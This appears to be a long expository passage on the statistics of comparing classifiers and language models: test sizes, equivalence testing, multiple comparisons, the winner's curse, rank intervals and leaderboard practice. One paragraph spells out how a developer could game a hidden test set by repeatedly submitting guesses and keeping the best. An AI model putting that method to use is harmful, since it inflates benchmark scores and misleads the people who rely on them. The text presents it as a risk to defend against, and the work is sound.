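If a classifier's answers vary from run to run, testing it twice gives a rough lower limit on how often it would disagree with an equally accurate classifier, since two different classifiers usually disagree at least as often as one does with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, asked a small language model to solve 40 hard mathematics and programming problems twice. On 9 of them (22.5%), one attempt was right and the other wrong. At that rate, detecting a 1-point gap in accuracy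 would take about 17,700 items.

A small pilot study is a less reliable guide to the smallest difference that matters. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) planned a comparison of four models on diagnoses in an emergency intensive care unit. In a pilot with 30 cases, the specialist model was right 72% of the time and the best general-purpose model 54%. The researchers adopted this 18-point gap as the smallest clinically important difference and calculated that they needed at least 156 cases, using a stricter significance level because they planned six comparisons. But an observed gap doesn't show how large a difference matters to patients, and a gap estimated from 30 cases is very uncertain.

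The pilot's disagreements also suggest a smaller gap. Only the specialist model was right on seven cases, and only the comparison model was right on four, a difference of 10 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point gap at the same stricter level would take about 440 cases by Connor's formula. The disagreement rate of 11 in 30 is uncertain too, with a 95% Wilson interval from 22% to 54%.

An analyst can check the estimate of how often the classifiers disagree partway through the test by counting the disagreements without looking at which classifier was right, and add items if there are more than expected. Adding items for this reason does not raise the risk of a false winner, because each disagreement between equally accurate classifiers is equally likely to favor either one, however many there are, but stopping early because one classifier is ahead does raise it.

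### Repeating answers instead of adding questions

Miller gives a version of the formula for language models that answer each question several times:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of answering correctly. Each σ² term is the average variance caused by one model's randomness, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers each model gives per question.

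In Miller's example, the models' answers have no randomness, ω² is 1/9 and the gap to detect is 3 points. The formula gives 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 is too high because Miller understates how much pairing reduces the variance. The correct value of 1/12 gives about 730 questions.

Miller then allows for randomness in the models' answers and fixes the test at 198 questions. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Asking each model 1,980 different questions once would require the same number of answers but reduce the smallest detectable gap to about 4.2 points. Repeating questions is therefore worthwhile mainly when new ones are scarce or expensive to write.

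### Claims of better performance in medical imaging

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. There were 126 papers on classifying images and 221 on segmentation (outlining structures such as organs). More than 80% of the papers claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported their conclusions with a significance test.

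In the classification papers, the median gap in accuracy between the best method and the runner-up was 1 percentage point, and the median test set had 500 images. If two methods disagree on 10% of 500 images, the smallest detectable gap is 4 points, and the chance of detecting a true 1-point gap is about 11%.

The researchers then estimated the probability that each claim was false, meaning that the runner-up was really at least as good as the winner. They could do this for only 43 classification papers, because the others did not report accuracy, a separate test set or its size in the necessary form. The probability was above 5% for 86% of these papers and above 30% for 58% of them. For the 131 segmentation papers they could analyse, the corresponding shares were 53% and 25%.

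In 86% of papers, the reported scores are too weak to rule out a tie or a reversal at the usual threshold, but this does not mean that 86% of the claims are false. The method starts with no preference between the two classifiers, so the probability that a claim is false is close to a one-sided p-value and cannot exceed 50%. A claim with a 30% chance of being false misses the threshold but is still more likely true than not.

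The calculation also depends on how often both methods are right about the same images, which papers rarely report. Christodoulou and colleagues measured this for five types of model on 12 other imaging tasks. The median share of images that both models got right was 67%. They used that figure for every paper, or the nearest possible value when the reported accuracies made 67% impossible.

That adjustment makes claims about accurate models look weaker than they are. If two models are 91% and 90% accurate, both must be right on at least 81% of images, so the method replaces 67% with 81%. But both are right on exactly 81% only if they never make an error on the same image. They would then disagree on 19% of images, more than two models with unrelated errors would, and real models tend to share errors. For models about 70% accurate, 67% implies that they share nearly all their errors, which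 may make claims look stronger than they are.

The researchers repeated the analysis with 47% and 83% and reached similar conclusions, but even 83% implies that the two accurate models disagree on 15% of images. The 86% is therefore a rough estimate, but the typical claim is weak under almost any assumption. With accuracies of 91% and 90% on 500 images, the probability of a false claim is about 30% if the models disagree on 19% of images and about 16% if they disagree on 5%. The probability falls below 5% only if they disagree on seven images or fewer.

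Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a test set needs at least 4,000 images, eight times the median size, to support an observed gap of 1 point. But a model that is truly 1 point better will lead by at least 1 point only about half the time, so a new study should plan for a larger test set.

### How to show a tie

A non-significant result is not evidence of a tie, although researchers often treat it that way. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. An equivalence test can show that a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, though no test can show that it is exactly zero.

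The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of 1 point, one test checks whether the data rule out B being worse by 1 point or more, and the other checks whether they rule out B being better by 1 point or more. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the analyst declares the classifiers equivalent. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −1 and +1 points.

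Suppose the two spam filters disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 messages, and B is right on 510 of these and A on 490. B's accuracy is then 0.2 points higher, with a standard error of 0.32. This gap is 3.8 standard errors above the lower margin of −1 point and 2.5 below the upper margin of +1, so both one-sided tests are significant. The 90% interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7 points, which is inside the margin.

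Identical test scores don't establish that two models are equally accurate. In Singh's data, a compressed model and its original got the same score on 198 questions but disagreed on 68, and each was right on 34 of those. The 90% interval for the difference in their accuracy runs from −6.9 to 6.9 percentage points.

For a true gap of zero, the number of items needed to show equivalence within a margin m is

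n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d / m²

The 1.28 gives 80% power. It is larger than the 0.84 in the formula for detecting a gap because the test can fail on either side of zero, so each side is allowed a 10% chance of failure. With 10% disagreement and a 1-point margin, the formula gives about 8,600 items, 9% more than detecting a 1-point gap requires. The company's 8,600 messages are therefore enough for both tests. Singh's published tables of item counts for equivalence tests use 0.84 in this formula, so those counts give 60% power instead of the stated 80%.

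If the true gap is 0.5 points, well inside the margin, a test with 8,600 items would show equivalence only about 42% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 25,000 items. With fewer than about 2,700 items, the 90% interval is always too wide to fit within the margin, so the test could not show equivalence even if the two classifiers scored exactly the same.

### Four possible verdicts

Running both tests has four possible outcomes. The examples use a 1-point margin and 10% disagreement. The last column uses a 2-point margin and is calculated from Singh's counts for 1,707 public comparisons, each between a compressed language model and its original on one task.

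| Verdict | Example | 95% interval for the gap (points) | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Share of Singh's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 1.8-point gap on 10,000 items | 1.2 to 2.4 | 1.3 to 2.3 | 22% |
| Equivalent | 0.2-point gap on 10,000 items | −0.4 to 0.8 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 6% |
| Both (a real but negligible gap) | 0.5-point gap on 40,000 items | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6% |
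| Undecided | 1.2-point gap on 500 items | −1.6 to 4.0 | −1.1 to 3.5 | 71% |

The 95% interval shows whether the classifiers differ, and the 90% interval shows whether they are equivalent. A 95% interval that excludes zero does not always mean that the gap matters. For example, an interval from 0.4 to 1.5 points also contains gaps smaller than the margin.

Most of the public comparisons are inconclusive because the tests had too few items to show either a difference or a tie. Developers often describe the compared models as equivalent anyway. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none of the claims used a margin set in advance.

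In very large tests, a difference is often both statistically significant and small enough to pass an equivalence test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for a trivial effect to be statistically significant. It reports the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would succeed, instead of choosing a margin. For the two spam filters, this smallest margin is 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.32, or about 0.7 points. Readers can then decide whether 0.7 points is negligible for their purposes. It would be misleading to choose a margin of 0.75 points after seeing the result and announce that the filters had passed.

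### Comparing a classifier with itself

Even a careful plan can contain a faulty formula or a software bug. One way to check for these errors is to run the whole procedure on a comparison where the true difference is known to be zero.

Kaplan includes such a check in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures whether further training makes models behave worse. Each of 40 model versions answers every question twice, and Kaplan compares the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The 95% intervals excluded zero for two versions on questions about self-interest, one on acceptance of human oversight, and none on harmful requests. Correct intervals would exclude zero for about two of the 40 versions on each set of questions.

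This is reassuring, but 40 comparisons are too few to reliably detect a moderate problem. If the true false positive rate were 10%, we would still have a 22% chance of seeing two or fewer false differences in 40 comparisons. Estimating a 5% rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 450 comparisons.

The earlier Kaplan study on making models cheaper to run added a second check using speculative decoding, a speed-up technique in which a small model proposes text and the full model accepts or rejects it. The strict form of this technique produces output with the same distribution as the full model's, apart from rounding errors, so the measured difference in quality should be zero. During development, this check exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

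In the final results, the same check gave a difference of −0.14 on a seven-point quality scale for one of the two models, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The interval excludes zero, which could reflect a small defect or be the one in 20 false alarms expected by chance when there is no real difference. The interval also lies within the margin of 0.3 that Kaplan had fixed in advance, so the verdict is "both" (different from zero and equivalent within the margin).

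Comparing a classifier with itself cannot reveal every problem. A judge biased toward one model's style will treat two runs of the same model alike, so the bias cancels. The effects of different equipment can also go unnoticed if both runs use the same machine. Kaplan found that scores for an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and warned against treating differences of that size as real when the two versions had run on different servers.

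Comparing a classifier with itself also fails to detect clustering, because a classifier has no advantage over itself on any group of items. To check for clustering, the analyst can toss a coin for each cluster to decide whether to swap A's and B's results on it. The swaps remove any average advantage but preserve the tendency of items in a cluster to favour the same classifier. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and runs the planned test on each version. If the test finds a significant difference much more than 5% of the time, its standard error is too small. This check also works for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same item, for which a self-comparison would give a gap of exactly zero.

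A procedure that never finds a difference would pass all these checks, so the analyst also needs a comparison with a known difference. Kaplan trained one copy of a model on correct medical advice and another on harmful advice. The second copy gave the desired answer to the self-interest questions 12 points less often, with an interval from 8 to 17 points. When answers are scored right or wrong, an analyst can simulate a second classifier by changing 5.5% of A's results from right to wrong and 4.5% from wrong to right. The simulated classifier is then 1 point less accurate than A and disagrees with it on 10% of items. In repeated samples of 7,800 items, the planned test should detect this gap about 80% of the time.

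## Many classifiers, repeated looks and reused test sets

The 5% limit on false winners covers only one planned comparison. But leaderboards compare dozens of classifiers, developers test again as results come in, and companies try many versions of a model before publishing one. Each extra comparison increases the chance that a gap will appear by luck.

Ten classifiers make 45 pairs. If all ten have the same true error rate and the analyst tests every pair at the 5% level, 2.25 tests will be significant on average. These false positives tend to occur together, because a classifier with a lucky score beats several others. The chance of at least one false positive is about 63%.

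The leader's score is also too high on average, an effect called the winner's curse. The best of ten independent scores from equally accurate classifiers is on average 1.54 standard errors above their true accuracy. If ten classifiers with a true error rate of 10% are each tested on their own 1,000 items, the leader will typically have a measured error rate of about 8.5%.

| Equally accurate classifiers | Pairs | Chance of at least one significant difference | Leader's average luck (standard errors) | Chance that the leader's 95% interval contains its true error rate |
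|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 0.56 | 95% |
| 5 | 10 | 29% | 1.16 | 88% |
| 10 | 45 | 63% | 1.54 | 78% |
| 20 | 190 | 92% | 1.87 | 60% |

When the classifiers answer the same items, their scores are correlated, so chance inflates the top score less. With ten classifiers and a correlation of 0.5, the average inflation drops from 1.54 standard errors to 1.09. The chance of a false difference stays at 63%, because paired tests lower the threshold for significance by the same proportion.

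### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest fix, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Ten classifiers form 45 pairs, so a p-value must be below 0.0011 to count as significant. If error rates are near 10% and each classifier is tested on its own 1,000 items, this raises the smallest significant gap from 2.6 percentage points to 4.4.

Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and finds more real differences. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons. The analyst then compares the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its cutoff.

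The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the same sorted list with looser cutoffs: 0.05 × 1/m for the smallest p-value, 0.05 × 2/m for the next, and so on. The analyst finds the largest p-value that meets its cutoff, then declares that difference and all those with smaller p-values significant.

Suppose an analyst compares a new classifier with six older ones.

| p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
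|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Significant differences** | **1** | **3** | **4** |

Without a correction, five would be significant.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of declaring any false difference at or below 5%. Suppose, for example, that four of the six older classifiers are exactly as accurate as the new one. The analyst can declare at most two real differences before the first false one, so the cutoff it must meet is at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of those four classifiers' p-values falls below 0.05/4 is at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another.

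Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the average share of declared differences that are false. With the limit set at 5%, about two of 40 declared differences may be false. This suits an analyst choosing which classifiers to study further, but Holm's correction is more suitable for announcing a winner. The standard proof for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, and comparisons between all pairs do not strictly meet either condition.

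### Nine models on one benchmark

Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, to reanalyse a table of nine models' scores from the 2024 report on Meta's Llama 3. The scores are from MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant. The correction has to cover every pair because the scores determine which models are adjacent.

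| Neighbouring models | Gap (points) | p-value without correction (normal approximation) | p-value after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.017 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.065 |

Without the correction, all eight gaps would be significant. The three pairs have identical corrected p-values because Holm's procedure never gives a larger raw p-value a smaller corrected one, so the value for the first pair carries over to the other two.

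The published table gives only each model's percentage, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test and notes that a paired test could only reduce the number of unresolved gaps. It would probably leave none, because a correlation of 0.1 between the models' scores would make all three gaps significant. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured a typical correlation of 0.5 between different organisations' models on another leaderboard.

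That argument treats the questions as independent, but MMLU groups them into 57 subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU using 100 wordings of the prompt. The models were clearly distinguishable when every answer counted as a separate unit. Treating the subjects as the sample left the average scores unchanged, but the intervals overlapped and three models could each have ranked fourth. The three gaps in the Llama table may therefore hold for these 57 subjects but not for knowledge in general.

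### Correcting the winner's score

Correcting p-values leaves the leader's score inflated. Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by repeatedly redrawing the benchmark's tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, they draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, and keep all 173 models' results on each task together. They rank the models on the redrawn tasks and subtract the new leader's score on the full benchmark from its score on the redrawn tasks. They average this difference over 5,000 redraws and multiply it by √(268/500), about 0.73, because a smaller sample is noisier. The same calculation gives a correction for every other rank.

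The redrawn sets are smaller than the original to handle ties between models. If two models are equally good, any gap between their scores on the original tasks is due to chance, but an ordinary bootstrap resamples as if the gap were real. Drawing fewer tasks makes the noise in each redraw larger than the gap, so the tied models swap ranks as they would on new tasks.

The proof assumes that models fall into groups, with exactly equal true scores within each group and clear gaps between groups. Xu and colleagues call this an idealisation, and warn that the correction can be too small or too large when true differences are about the size of the noise. They tested the correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, it reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench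 Verified, it reduced the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the corrected score was still typically about 1.5 points from the true score.

On the real benchmark, the correction lowers the two leaders' shared score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The group of 13 models that could not be separated from the top is based on a range of ranks for each model that covers 80% of the redraws. If the ranges cover 95%, the group grows to 24 models.

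Seven of the 13 record gains in 2025 were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. This comparison is rough, because each previous record was also a winner's score and so was probably inflated too. A paired test is more direct. The median gain of 0.8 points is four tasks out of 500, and under the chi-squared version of McNemar's test, a lead of four tasks is significant only if the new model solved every task that the old one did.

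The correction is largest on benchmarks with few tasks. It reached 3.9 points on a 50-task benchmark, where 19 of 81 models were in the leading group. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, the same increase needed to halve the width of an interval.

### Confidence sets for ranks

An analyst can find which ranks a classifier could truly hold by counting significant differences, as Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) do in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*. They illustrate the method with five American commuting zones, ranked by how well children from poor families do as adults.

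Trenton ranks third of the five. The researchers compute intervals for the differences between Trenton and each of the other four, widened so that, in 95% of samples, all four contain the true differences. One zone is significantly better than Trenton, one is significantly worse, and two are unresolved. Trenton's true rank could therefore be second, third or fourth.

How much the intervals widen depends on how many comparisons have to hold at once. The software package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) finds the multiplier by simulating random scores with the same standard errors and correlations and recording the largest standardised gap each time. For ten classifiers with equally precise, independent scores, the usual multiplier of 1.96 becomes about 2.7 for one classifier's rank and 3.2 for all ten ranks together. The package can also list every classifier that might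 be among the best few. This list contains all the true top classifiers in at least 95% of samples, so a leaderboard could print it instead of naming one winner.

These sets use the differences between scores, so they account for correlation between the scores. Arena's rank spread does not, because it compares separate intervals. The sets also remain valid when true scores are tied or nearly tied, unlike an ordinary bootstrap of the ranks. Mogstad and colleagues prove that the bootstrap's coverage falls towards zero as the number of tied populations grows.

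Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found the same weakness in simulations. Bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks about 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with ties. Neuhof and Benjamini's own intervals, which count paired tests after Holm's correction, contained the true ranks 98% of the time even with ties. Xu and colleagues' smaller redraws fix the problem for exact ties, but their ranges estimate where a model would place on newly drawn tasks, not its true rank.

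Neuhof and Benjamini also predict a model's rank on a new dataset by combining its rank intervals from datasets already tested. On TabArena, which compares 44 models on 51 collections of tabular data, they allowed a 5% error rate within each dataset and 50% across datasets. The resulting intervals are guaranteed to contain the rank on a new dataset only 45% of the time, not 95%. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies Mogstad and colleagues' counting method to scores that vary with the prompt, so a model can have a different set of possible ranks for each kind of question.

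Ignoring uncertainty in ranks can lead to poor decisions. Mogstad and colleagues re-examined an experiment that helped low-income families in the Seattle area move to neighbourhoods ranked in the top third of the county for estimated upward mobility. Upward mobility in those neighbourhoods was not significantly higher than in the rest.

### Adding items until the gap is significant

Even with only two classifiers, repeated checking often produces a false winner. Suppose A and B are equally accurate, and the analyst tests the gap after every 1,000 items, stopping as soon as it is significant. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) gives a false positive rate of about 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. If the analyst keeps testing indefinitely, a false winner is certain to appear.

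LMArena, Arena's predecessor, had a stopping rule of this kind. Under its 2025 *Leaderboard Policy*, LMArena stopped testing a public model after 3,000 votes, or earlier if the model's interval was narrow enough to distinguish it from its neighbours. A model with a lucky run could separate from its neighbours sooner and enter the leaderboard with an inflated score.

The simplest fix is to choose the number of items in advance and test once. An analyst who wants to stop early can plan a fixed number of looks with stricter cutoffs. Pocock's method uses the same cutoff at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts with a very strict cutoff and relaxes it at later looks. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of items. In 95% of tests, every interval in the series contains the true gap, so the analyst can look as often as they like and stop at any time for any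 reason.

The table uses standard results for a 5% test with 80% power.

| Plan | Cutoff (standard errors) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 1.96 | None |
| Five looks, Pocock | 2.41 each time | Maximum sample 23% larger |
| Five looks, O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28, 2.04 | Maximum sample 3% larger |
| Unlimited looks, confidence sequence | About 3.0 at its narrowest | Interval at least 55% wider |

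With planned looks, the average test is often shorter than a fixed one when there is a real difference, because it can stop early. A confidence sequence requires more data. For the two spam filters in the earlier plan, with 8,600 messages and 10% disagreement, the ordinary interval is the observed gap ± 0.67 points. A common type of confidence sequence, tuned to be narrowest at that size, gives ± 1.03 points. Matching the ordinary width would take about 2.4 times as many messages. The extra width is worth accepting when nobody knows in advance how long testing will last, as on a leaderboard that collects votes indefinitely.

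### Testing many variants in private

A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score benefits from the winner's curse, and readers can't tell. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had 10 private models there between January and March 2025.

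The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to measure the effect of luck. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from choosing the best of several variants, but the paper puts it at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

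LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. The simulation drew scores from a normal curve whose spread the researchers chose, and that spread determined the gain. LMArena's own simulation put the gain at about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. LMArena also points out that the identical copies' intervals overlap. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, adds that the original simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that finding the truly best variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark.

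The arithmetic supports LMArena on the size of the effect. A model with about 4,000 votes had an interval of ± 10 points in November 2026, which implies a standard error of about 6 points at 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would then score about 13 points too high on average. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is also consistent with chance, at about 1.1 times its standard error (p = 0.27).

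But a small bias can decide a close ranking. Arena's leader was 7 points ahead of second place on 22 November 2026. The bias remains even when the copies' intervals overlap, because a company that can pick the higher of two scores will gain on average even if the difference between them is not significant.

Fresh votes reduce the inflation. If the original 3,000 votes stay in the total, an 11-point inflation falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and keeps shrinking as more arrive. In September 2025, LMArena began marking the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until they had enough fresh votes. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps that label and still lets companies test several variants in private.

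Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tried with its published lead still significant after correction. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, because near-identical variants tend to score high or low together. Suppose 27 variants are all exactly as good as a rival, and their scores have a correlation of 0.56 with one another and 0.5 with the rival's. By Yang and Chen's formula, the best variant would beat the rival in an uncorrected one-sided 5% test about 35% of the time. With 27 independent comparisons, the figure would be 75%.

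Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. Of 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different organisations, 391 were not significant even before allowing for hidden variants. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors, which would remain significant with as many as 13 to 17 hidden variants, depending on their assumed correlation. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant with 27 hidden variants, a number taken from Meta's tests on Arena. Yang and Chen do not claim that any of these organisations tested variants in secret.

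### How a hidden test set leaks

Yang and Chen's calculation covers only a fixed set of variants. Using each score to design the next variant can inflate scores much further.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items with secret answers. A developer submits random guesses, sees the score, and reverses every answer if the score is below 50%. Each set of guesses now matches the secret answers on about 51.3% of items, by luck. After about 100 submissions, the developer takes the majority answer for each item and scores about 60%, which is more than six standard errors above 50%. On new items, the same method would be right half the time.

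*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes how developers in public competitions can overfit to a test set they have never seen, citing a 2015 result by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If those had been independent entries that all had a true score of 50%, the best would have scored about 69% by luck. Real entries differ in quality and share many errors, so this figure only illustrates how much luck can raise the top score on 100 tasks.

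Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, splits its test sets in two. Competitors see their scores on one part throughout the competition, and the other part decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Developers trying to build better classifiers seem to leak far less information from the test set into their work than a deliberate attack would.

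Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, which hides most small, lucky gains. A developer can also set some items aside, choose the best of ten variants on the rest, and then compare that variant with its rival once on the items set aside. The 5% limit then applies again.
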